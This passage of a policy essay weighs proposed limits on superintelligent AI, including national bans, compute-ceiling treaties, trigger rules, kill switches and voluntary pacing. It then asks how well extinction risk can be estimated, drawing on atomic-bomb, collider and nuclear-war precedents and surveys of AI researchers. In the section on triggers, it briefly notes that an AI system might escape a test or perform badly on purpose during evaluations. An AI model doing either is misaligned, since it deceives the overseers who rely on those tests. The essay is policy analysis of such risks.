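Many supporters of a ban think the chance of extinction is far higher than 1 percent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. If he is right, almost any ban that works is worth having. How strict the limits should be is a harder question for someone who accepts the arguments for restraint but puts the danger at 1 percent.

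Suppose a ban would remove half the danger and create no new risk. Using the earlier figure of $4,828 trillion for all American lives, the ban would be worth about $24 trillion at a risk of 1 percent and about $1,200 trillion at 50 percent. In the earlier example of very rapid AI growth, Americans would forgo $184 trillion of output over ten years. The ban would be worth giving up all of that growth if the risk were above around 8 percent, but less than about an eighth of it if the risk were 1 percent. As before, counting every dollar equally overstates the loss, but the argument still depends heavily on the probability.

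When the probability of extinction is low, any new danger a ban creates can also more easily cancel its benefit. Halving a 1 percent risk lowers it by only half a percentage point, which a small new danger could offset. If the risk is 50 percent, a ban that halves it lowers it by 25 points, so the ban could still help even if it gave a reckless rival some advantage.

At a 1 percent risk of extinction, the case for a ban is weaker, but it still supports a temporary ban on AI systems well beyond those that bring most of the benefits, provided the main rivals join. It doesn't support a permanent ban if only living people count, because on Jones's assumptions accepting that risk is better than giving up AI forever. Counting future generations could justify a permanent ban, but only if the ban lowered the overall risk. The October 2025 letter fits the case for a temporary ban better than either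 bill does, because it says when the prohibition should end.

### A ceiling on computing power

A compute ceiling limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Engineers can calculate that number before training begins, which they cannot do for a model's ability to overpower a government. This does not mean that foreign inspectors could confirm the number.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published the most detailed draft treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023,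 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models.

Under the draft, owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters would be exempt because even 16 H100s would typically need about five years to reach the ceiling.

Even with a ceiling on computing power, AI models would keep improving through better data and methods, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If better methods every year halved the computing power needed for a given result, a permitted training run could match GPT-4 after a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. That would make the treaty more effective but far more intrusive, because governments would have to police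 research as well as hardware.

Their treaty would allow members to take protective measures, including force as a last resort, against a state trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never joined. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a milder arrangement in which the NATO countries and China sign but can't shut down each other's data centres. A government that cheated might face sanctions, but signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some researchers have proposed a system, not yet built, that would give each signatory a digital key to the others' AI hardware, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

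To deter cheating on AI agreements, David Manheim suggests in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026) that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks one should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence that learned of this norm might then refuse to reward its creators for cheating. But the threat works only if the cheat's system followed such norms, and developers who could be sure of building such systems would have less need for the agreement.

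No government has adopted the draft treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Limits that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also write a rule that takes effect only when something specific happens. Such a rule needs a sign of danger, a way to detect it, and a consequence. The sign can be a capability, such as an AI system being able to copy itself to other computers without help, or a failure, such as the system escaping from a test. The consequence might be a halt to training or an order to shut down a data centre.

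Triggers weaken the objection that governments shouldn't coerce people based on a guess, because developers stay free until evidence of danger appears. They are especially attractive when the probability of danger is small. If the technology is 99 percent likely to be safe, a good trigger will probably never halt development, whereas a ban imposes its full burden whether or not the technology is dangerous.

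Alongside its ban, ControlAI's draft includes a trigger that would let a British minister issue an emergency direction when one of the four dangerous skills reached or approached a level that threatened national security. The minister could direct a company to stop an activity even if the company had broken no law. The direction would last up to six months, and the minister could renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. Anyone who ignored it could face up to two years in prison.

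Sobel also proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that it would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The government rejected the idea. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome that the power had limits, because a superintelligent system would be more capable than the officials trying to stop it. Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* says that members of both parties in the US Congress sponsored a related AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems.

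Amodei's proposal that the government test advanced models and block dangerous ones works in a similar way, with a failed test as the trigger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants stricter conditions. Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, calls for licences that companies must obtain before they develop a system and again before they release it. Companies would have to show that their systems are safe, whereas under a trigger the government has to show that a system is dangerous. Aguirre would also halt recursive self-improvement immediately.

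The main weakness of a trigger is that people may notice the sign too late. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months, evaluators test for it every six months, and officials take two more months to act. In the worst case, the capability crosses the trigger level just after a test, and eight months pass before officials act. By then, the capability has grown to four times that level. Legislators would have to require more frequent tests or set the trigger at a quarter of the level they fear. Even that margin might not be enough if the capability jumped suddenly.

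Tests can also miss what a system can do. Users sometimes find better ways to draw out a model's abilities months after its release, and a system might perform badly on purpose. By the time a test gives an alarming result, the company has spent the money and has a product to sell, so it has reasons to dispute the result. A rule triggered by a failure rather than a capability would rest on clearer evidence, but the first serious failure could be the disaster itself. Triggers therefore work well for dangers that grow gradually and visibly, but poorly for one that might appear without warning, unless evaluators test during training and the rule halts work well before the dangerous point.

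### Slowing down by agreement

Voluntary pacing requires no new law and relies on companies' promises to develop AI more slowly or let outsiders check their work. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

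Pacing could give safety researchers more time and let people learn from each generation of systems before the next arrives, so Miotti's claim that it would do nothing is too strong. A two-year delay would help if researchers used it to make systems easier to control. But pacing doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence before that work has succeeded.

A voluntary slowdown is also hard to sustain. Finke describes companies that want to slow down, or claim to, but fear that a competitor would overtake them. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so even a voluntary slowdown may need the government's permission. By the end of November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was asking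 for legislation, though he still opposed a pause.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't forbid any kind of system. An executive order that Trump signed in June created a process, also voluntary, for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

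Governments have made similarly loose commitments to each other. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The same week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and neither limits what anyone may build.

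There has been little progress since then. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing models before release, but he didn't say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the following week. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he didn't explain what those would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

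Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that by 28 November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The talks may still be useful, since governments used to discussing AI accidents could negotiate a treaty faster. For now, either side can leave the talks without breaking a legal duty.

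### How a limit should end

A limit that cannot be lifted may deny people the benefits of AI long after the danger has passed, but one that is too easy to lift may lapse while the danger remains. Finke looked for a model in eight earlier sets of agreements, covering warships, nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None names a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and end it. Most of their exit clauses are for countries that want to leave early.

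The notice a country must give before leaving a treaty varies widely. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and number of battleships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The Biological Weapons Convention requires only three months, though no country has left it. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, countries usually can't leave it under the general law of treaties unless every party consents.

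Finke then considers seven ways to relax a compute ceiling. He grades most of them on whether the limit would relax only when the danger had really fallen, how clearly governments could verify that the condition for relaxing it had been met, how much freedom governments would keep, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| When the ceiling would rise | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
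|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
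| On conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grade for a period without incidents seems too high. Weak systems could behave well under the ceiling for years without showing that stronger ones would. Finke also notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

Only readiness gets a high grade for accuracy, and it is hard to define. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the risk of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit, but they might not accept the answer. A specific technical test would be clearer. Finke describes one in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten cases, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public. A treaty that relied on the first result would have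 relaxed its limit too soon.

Finke therefore recommends setting a ceiling now and choosing the conditions for raising it later. The ceiling would apply for five years while a new international body proposed conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the ceiling for two years or let the agreement end. Finke adapted this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they accepted binding cuts. He reverses the order because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

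Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members would have time to respond before it overtook them. If no such country existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The weak point comes after five years, when a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension, and wait for the treaty to end. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase, which would stop one country from blocking it. The ceiling could also rise in small steps if talks failed, which would avoid the rush that worries Bostrom.

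Both national bills have the opposite problem. The British draft has no expiry date, the American ban is permanent, and the American pause would last until a department that doesn't yet exist had finished its rules. A legislature can always repeal a law, but it may not get round to it. The British draft already requires ministers to justify each renewal of an emergency direction. Parliament could apply a similar rule to the ban, with a longer interval, so that the ban would lapse unless members voted each time to renew it.

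The table sets out the main options, from strictest to loosest.

| Option | What it forbids | Who is bound | Consequence of breach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel bill, in ControlAI's draft | Building or running superintelligence; automating AI research | If passed, anyone acting in the UK, including the government | Up to life in prison; for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | Repeal by Parliament |
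| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI during a pause | If passed, people and companies under US law | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution | Pause ends once federal rules exist; ban ends only by repeal |
| October 2025 letter | Developing superintelligence | Nobody | None | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | If adopted, a coalition led by the US and China | Protective measures, with force as a last resort | Conditions include proven methods of control, safeguards against misuse and a monitored global project |
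| Finke's version of a compute treaty | Training above an agreed ceiling | If adopted, NATO members and China | Mainly loss of reputation; possibly sanctions | Five years, then agreed conditions; withdrawal with four months' notice |
| Emergency direction in ControlAI's draft | Whatever a minister specifies once a dangerous skill is near | If passed, the company that receives the order | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Six months unless renewed |
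| White House accord | No type of AI; companies promise controls and audits | Six companies, by promise only | None in law | Companies can stop complying |
| US-China dialogue | Nothing | Neither country | None | Either country can stop talking |

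## Can the probability be known well enough to act on?

How strict a limit should be depends heavily on whether the chance of extinction is nearer 1 percent or 50 percent, and estimates for AI span that whole range. Scientists and officials faced the same difficulty earlier with atomic bombs, particle colliders and nuclear war. They could calculate some of those dangers from known physics, but for others they had little more than judgement.

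### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might behave. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the first reactions might heat the surrounding air enough to start more, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed further experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

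Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, and he found it incredibly unlikely that the bomb would drive enough of them together. He told Horgan in an interview, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the danger never crossed his mind at the first test in July 1945, and that he worried a part he had helped design would fail.

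Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. For each temperature, they compared how fast fusion would add energy to the air with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. The fire could spread only if fusion added energy faster than the air lost it. Where they lacked data, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain, and only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air that much. The three men admitted that some more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and they asked for more experiments. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured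 the reaction with a new accelerator and found it rarer than the three had assumed.

In a much-repeated account from 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths.

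There are good reasons to doubt this account. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cannot see how any calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Bethe gave two different explanations. He told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", but decades earlier he had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her. Horgan also gives a different number, one in three million.

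Bethe knew enough about nuclei to rule the danger out before the test, so he didn't need a number like Compton's. Others could check his reasoning in a laboratory without risking the atmosphere. Nobody can do the same for superintelligence, because no theory predicts what a system far more capable than people would do, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from weaker systems.

Known physics doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which Los Alamos designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The calculation in the ignition report was safer because it only had to show that one rate was lower than another, and it used assumptions chosen to exaggerate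 the danger.

### The collider reviews

In 1999 the public began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. One fear was that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one of them could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Theorists had strong arguments against this, but they understood strange matter much less well than nitrogen.

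Two groups of physicists therefore looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. One group, writing for Brookhaven, reasoned that dangerous strangelets would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. It used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years of operation, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion depending on the assumptions. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

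Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that these limits were not small. With 6 billion people alive, the CERN group's limit allowed for 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious one allowed for 60,000. He guessed that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The head of the CERN group called multiplying the probability by the population "absurd". The Brookhaven group had written in its first draft that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent complained. The group also came to accept that every limit based on observation could fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, as Kent points out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

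The true risk can be far below an upper limit, and Kent stresses that it may well be zero. But he thinks a limit people rely on should be reassuring on its own. For comparison, he uses British rules on nuclear waste, which don't accept a yearly chance above one in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. He also wants society to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone builds a risky machine, with help from experts who have no stake in the machine.

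People later feared that collisions in CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. The main review, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008, gave no probability. It made three arguments, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed. Known physics implies that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they are stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned odds below 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford, but questions whether such a number means much.

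### When the argument itself may be wrong

Odds of 1 in 10^40 leave out the chance that the physicists made a mistake. Ord and colleagues put it back in. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

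One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in top journals do. The CERN group's argument about exploding stars took around 30 steps, so even with a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, it would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. The safety case for RHIC had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the machine had been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected argument still gave a very low risk.

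The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. When a safety argument is flawed, the thing it concerns is usually safe anyway. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. The formula also makes it very hard to meet the 1-in-10^15 standard that Kent took from the nuclear waste rules. An argument with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong could meet it only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 1 in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that for a new experiment.

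Critics say that such reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it. Strangelets and superintelligence are different because people can describe how they might cause a disaster.

The correction matters mostly when someone claims that a risk is tiny, and hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent. For AI, it applies to developers who say they have shown a system to be safe. Suppose a company estimates from its tests that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1-in-20 chance that the tests are misleading, and a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe if they are. The overall chance is then about 1 in 200. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, so the company would need independent checks without the same weakness.

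### The odds of nuclear war

The probability of nuclear war depends on what leaders and officers do in a crisis, so it can't be calculated from physics. Even people who lived through the same crisis disagree about the odds. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, reported that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviets going to war was "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought that the risk of nuclear escalation had been closer to 1 in 100.

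Estimates of the yearly risk vary almost as widely. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, put the yearly chance of a world war starting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. In 2019 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated the yearly chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 percent and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.4 percent. These figures are for the outbreak of war, not extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000.

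Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear use would be 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be 92 percent. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The record is strong evidence against much higher rates, because at 5 percent a year the chance would be under 2 percent.

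These estimates came decades after governments had negotiated the main arms treaties, so the negotiators can't have relied on them.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate for AI

For AI, there is no accepted theory to calculate from and very little history, so the estimates come from asking people. The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Its main question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in the 2023 round, with answers from 0 to 100 percent. The median was 5 percent.

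AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before any of this year's incidents. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median estimate had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

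The sample has obvious weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about a tenth of them, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But even if every researcher who didn't reply would have answered zero, the mean would still be nearly 2 percent, so that bias alone can't explain the result. Staff at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

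The wording of the questions is a further problem. The main question sets no deadline and includes outcomes that people would survive. In 2023 AI Impacts asked other researchers how likely it was that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would lead to the same outcomes. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for the main question, even though this narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one. Answers about timing are no more consistent. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098.

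A broad definition of catastrophe can make experts seem more alarmed than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how much harm AI might do within five years. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

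Well-known individuals offer no firmer basis. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, but he gave no number. Someone also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, which gave about 10 percent, but this adds almost nothing because the models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys.

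The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in its 2022 tournament. It brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The table compares their estimates with those from the AI Impacts surveys.

| Who | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
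| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |

### Why they didn't converge

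The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. At the end, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

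Several explanations are plausible. People who choose to study a danger tend to be worried about it already. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and humanity has never gone extinct, whereas many experts think the past is a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. Superforecasters also distrust long chains of reasoning, because every step has to be right. And nothing that happened during the tournament could prove either group wrong. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so it rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

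In a follow-up study, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend about two months reading and discussing each other's arguments. Their views hardly changed. The worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding, and the two groups expected fairly similar things of the next few years. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such harm, and whether people would have time to adapt.

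Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at 2.3 percent, and the experts had put it at 8.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are also right about extinction.

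The institute has since set up a standing panel that makes specific forecasts about AI and checks them over time. In spring 2026, one question concerned an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The results will gradually show who predicts AI's progress well, but they can't show who is right about extinction.

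### Whether the figures are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these numbers. Their essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), which Tokson criticised, looks at where a trustworthy probability could come from. Insurers rely on past cases, but no past case is much like losing control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but there are no such laws for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement.

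Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly, none will happen. But even if 1 percent were correct, there would be a 37 percent chance that none happened, so a hundred forecasts would barely distinguish a forecaster who is right from one who is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

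*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers have to use rough expert judgement whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after engineers had warned NASA not to launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, only their own assessment, but NASA still had to launch or wait. The shuttle's later history supports the paper's argument. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. But the engineers were judging a machine they had built and had seen its seals erode on earlier flights, whereas AI researchers are judging a system that doesn't exist yet.

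A government that refuses to use a probability estimate still has to decide whether to limit AI. If it declines to because the estimates are unreliable, it does what it would do if it were confident that the risk was low. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to make the case for it. That principle is reasonable, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want limits, and people who think developers should have to prove their systems safe reject it.

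Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures can't distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent. A wording change alone doubled the median in 2023. But that imprecision doesn't justify treating the risk as one in a million. Half the researchers in the latest survey put it at 10 percent or more. Someone who thinks there is even a 1-in-1,000 chance that those researchers are right should put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or higher, which still counts as small but non-negligible. A lower estimate would require the kind of confidence Bethe had about nitrogen, and nobody has done a comparable calculation for AI.

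### How precise the number has to be

Among supporters of limits, those who reason from expected loss most need an estimate of the probability of extinction, but a rough one is often enough. In the earlier example, a limit that cost $3 trillion was worth it if it lowered that probability by at least 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points. The tournament's experts put the probability at 3 percent and its superforecasters at 0.38 percent. Taken at face value, both estimates would justify the limit if it removed half the danger, but only the experts' would if it removed a tenth. A limit that gave up very rapid growth, at a cost of $184 trillion, would not be worth it on either estimate, even if it removed the danger completely. At the latest survey median of 10 percent, it would have to remove nearly two-fifths of the danger.

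These comparisons are crude because the forecasts run to 2100, while the example counted only people now alive. A larger problem is that the headline questions in the surveys and the tournament cover only how likely extinction is, not how far a particular limit would reduce it or what new risks the limit would create. Better estimates of the total danger therefore wouldn't show whether a limit would reduce it overall. By the superforecasters' estimate, a limit that halved the danger would do no good if it also created a 1-in-500 chance of a reckless rival causing extinction.

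People who rely on precaution can make their case without a numerical probability, but they must show that the threat is realistic, that the limit gives up little, and that it doesn't create a comparable threat. Evidence can defeat such a case, as when Bethe's calculation showed that burning the atmosphere was not a realistic threat. People who argue from consent don't need a number to show that a few companies shouldn't decide for everyone. They do need one to weigh a healthy person's complaint against a patient's, because the difference between 1 and 10 percent can change the answer.

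Opponents who appeal to lost benefits also depend on a probability, because the best delay in Bostrom's table varies with the initial risk. Only the objection that governments may not coerce people on the basis of a guess doesn't depend on one. Support for restraint doesn't seem to depend on one either. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

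People who would let developers proceed once they have shown a system to be safe need not agree in advance on how dangerous it is, but they must agree on how safe is safe enough. Following Kent's advice, people without a stake in the result should help set that standard before anyone has a finished system to defend. Suppose a legislature required the chance of extinction to be below 1 in 10,000. If misleading tests would leave a 1-in-10 chance of extinction, the tests would have to be misleading less than once in a thousand times. To demonstrate that, evaluators would need a very long record of checking advanced systems, which they have barely begun to build.

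## Test bans and limits on superpower arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted binding limits on nuclear tests in 1963 and on long-range missiles in 1972. Letters, telegrams and minutes from the time suggest that fear of human extinction was at most one of their reasons, and often not the strongest. The two governments also worried about radioactive milk, surprise attack, the cost of missiles, and China or West Germany getting the bomb.

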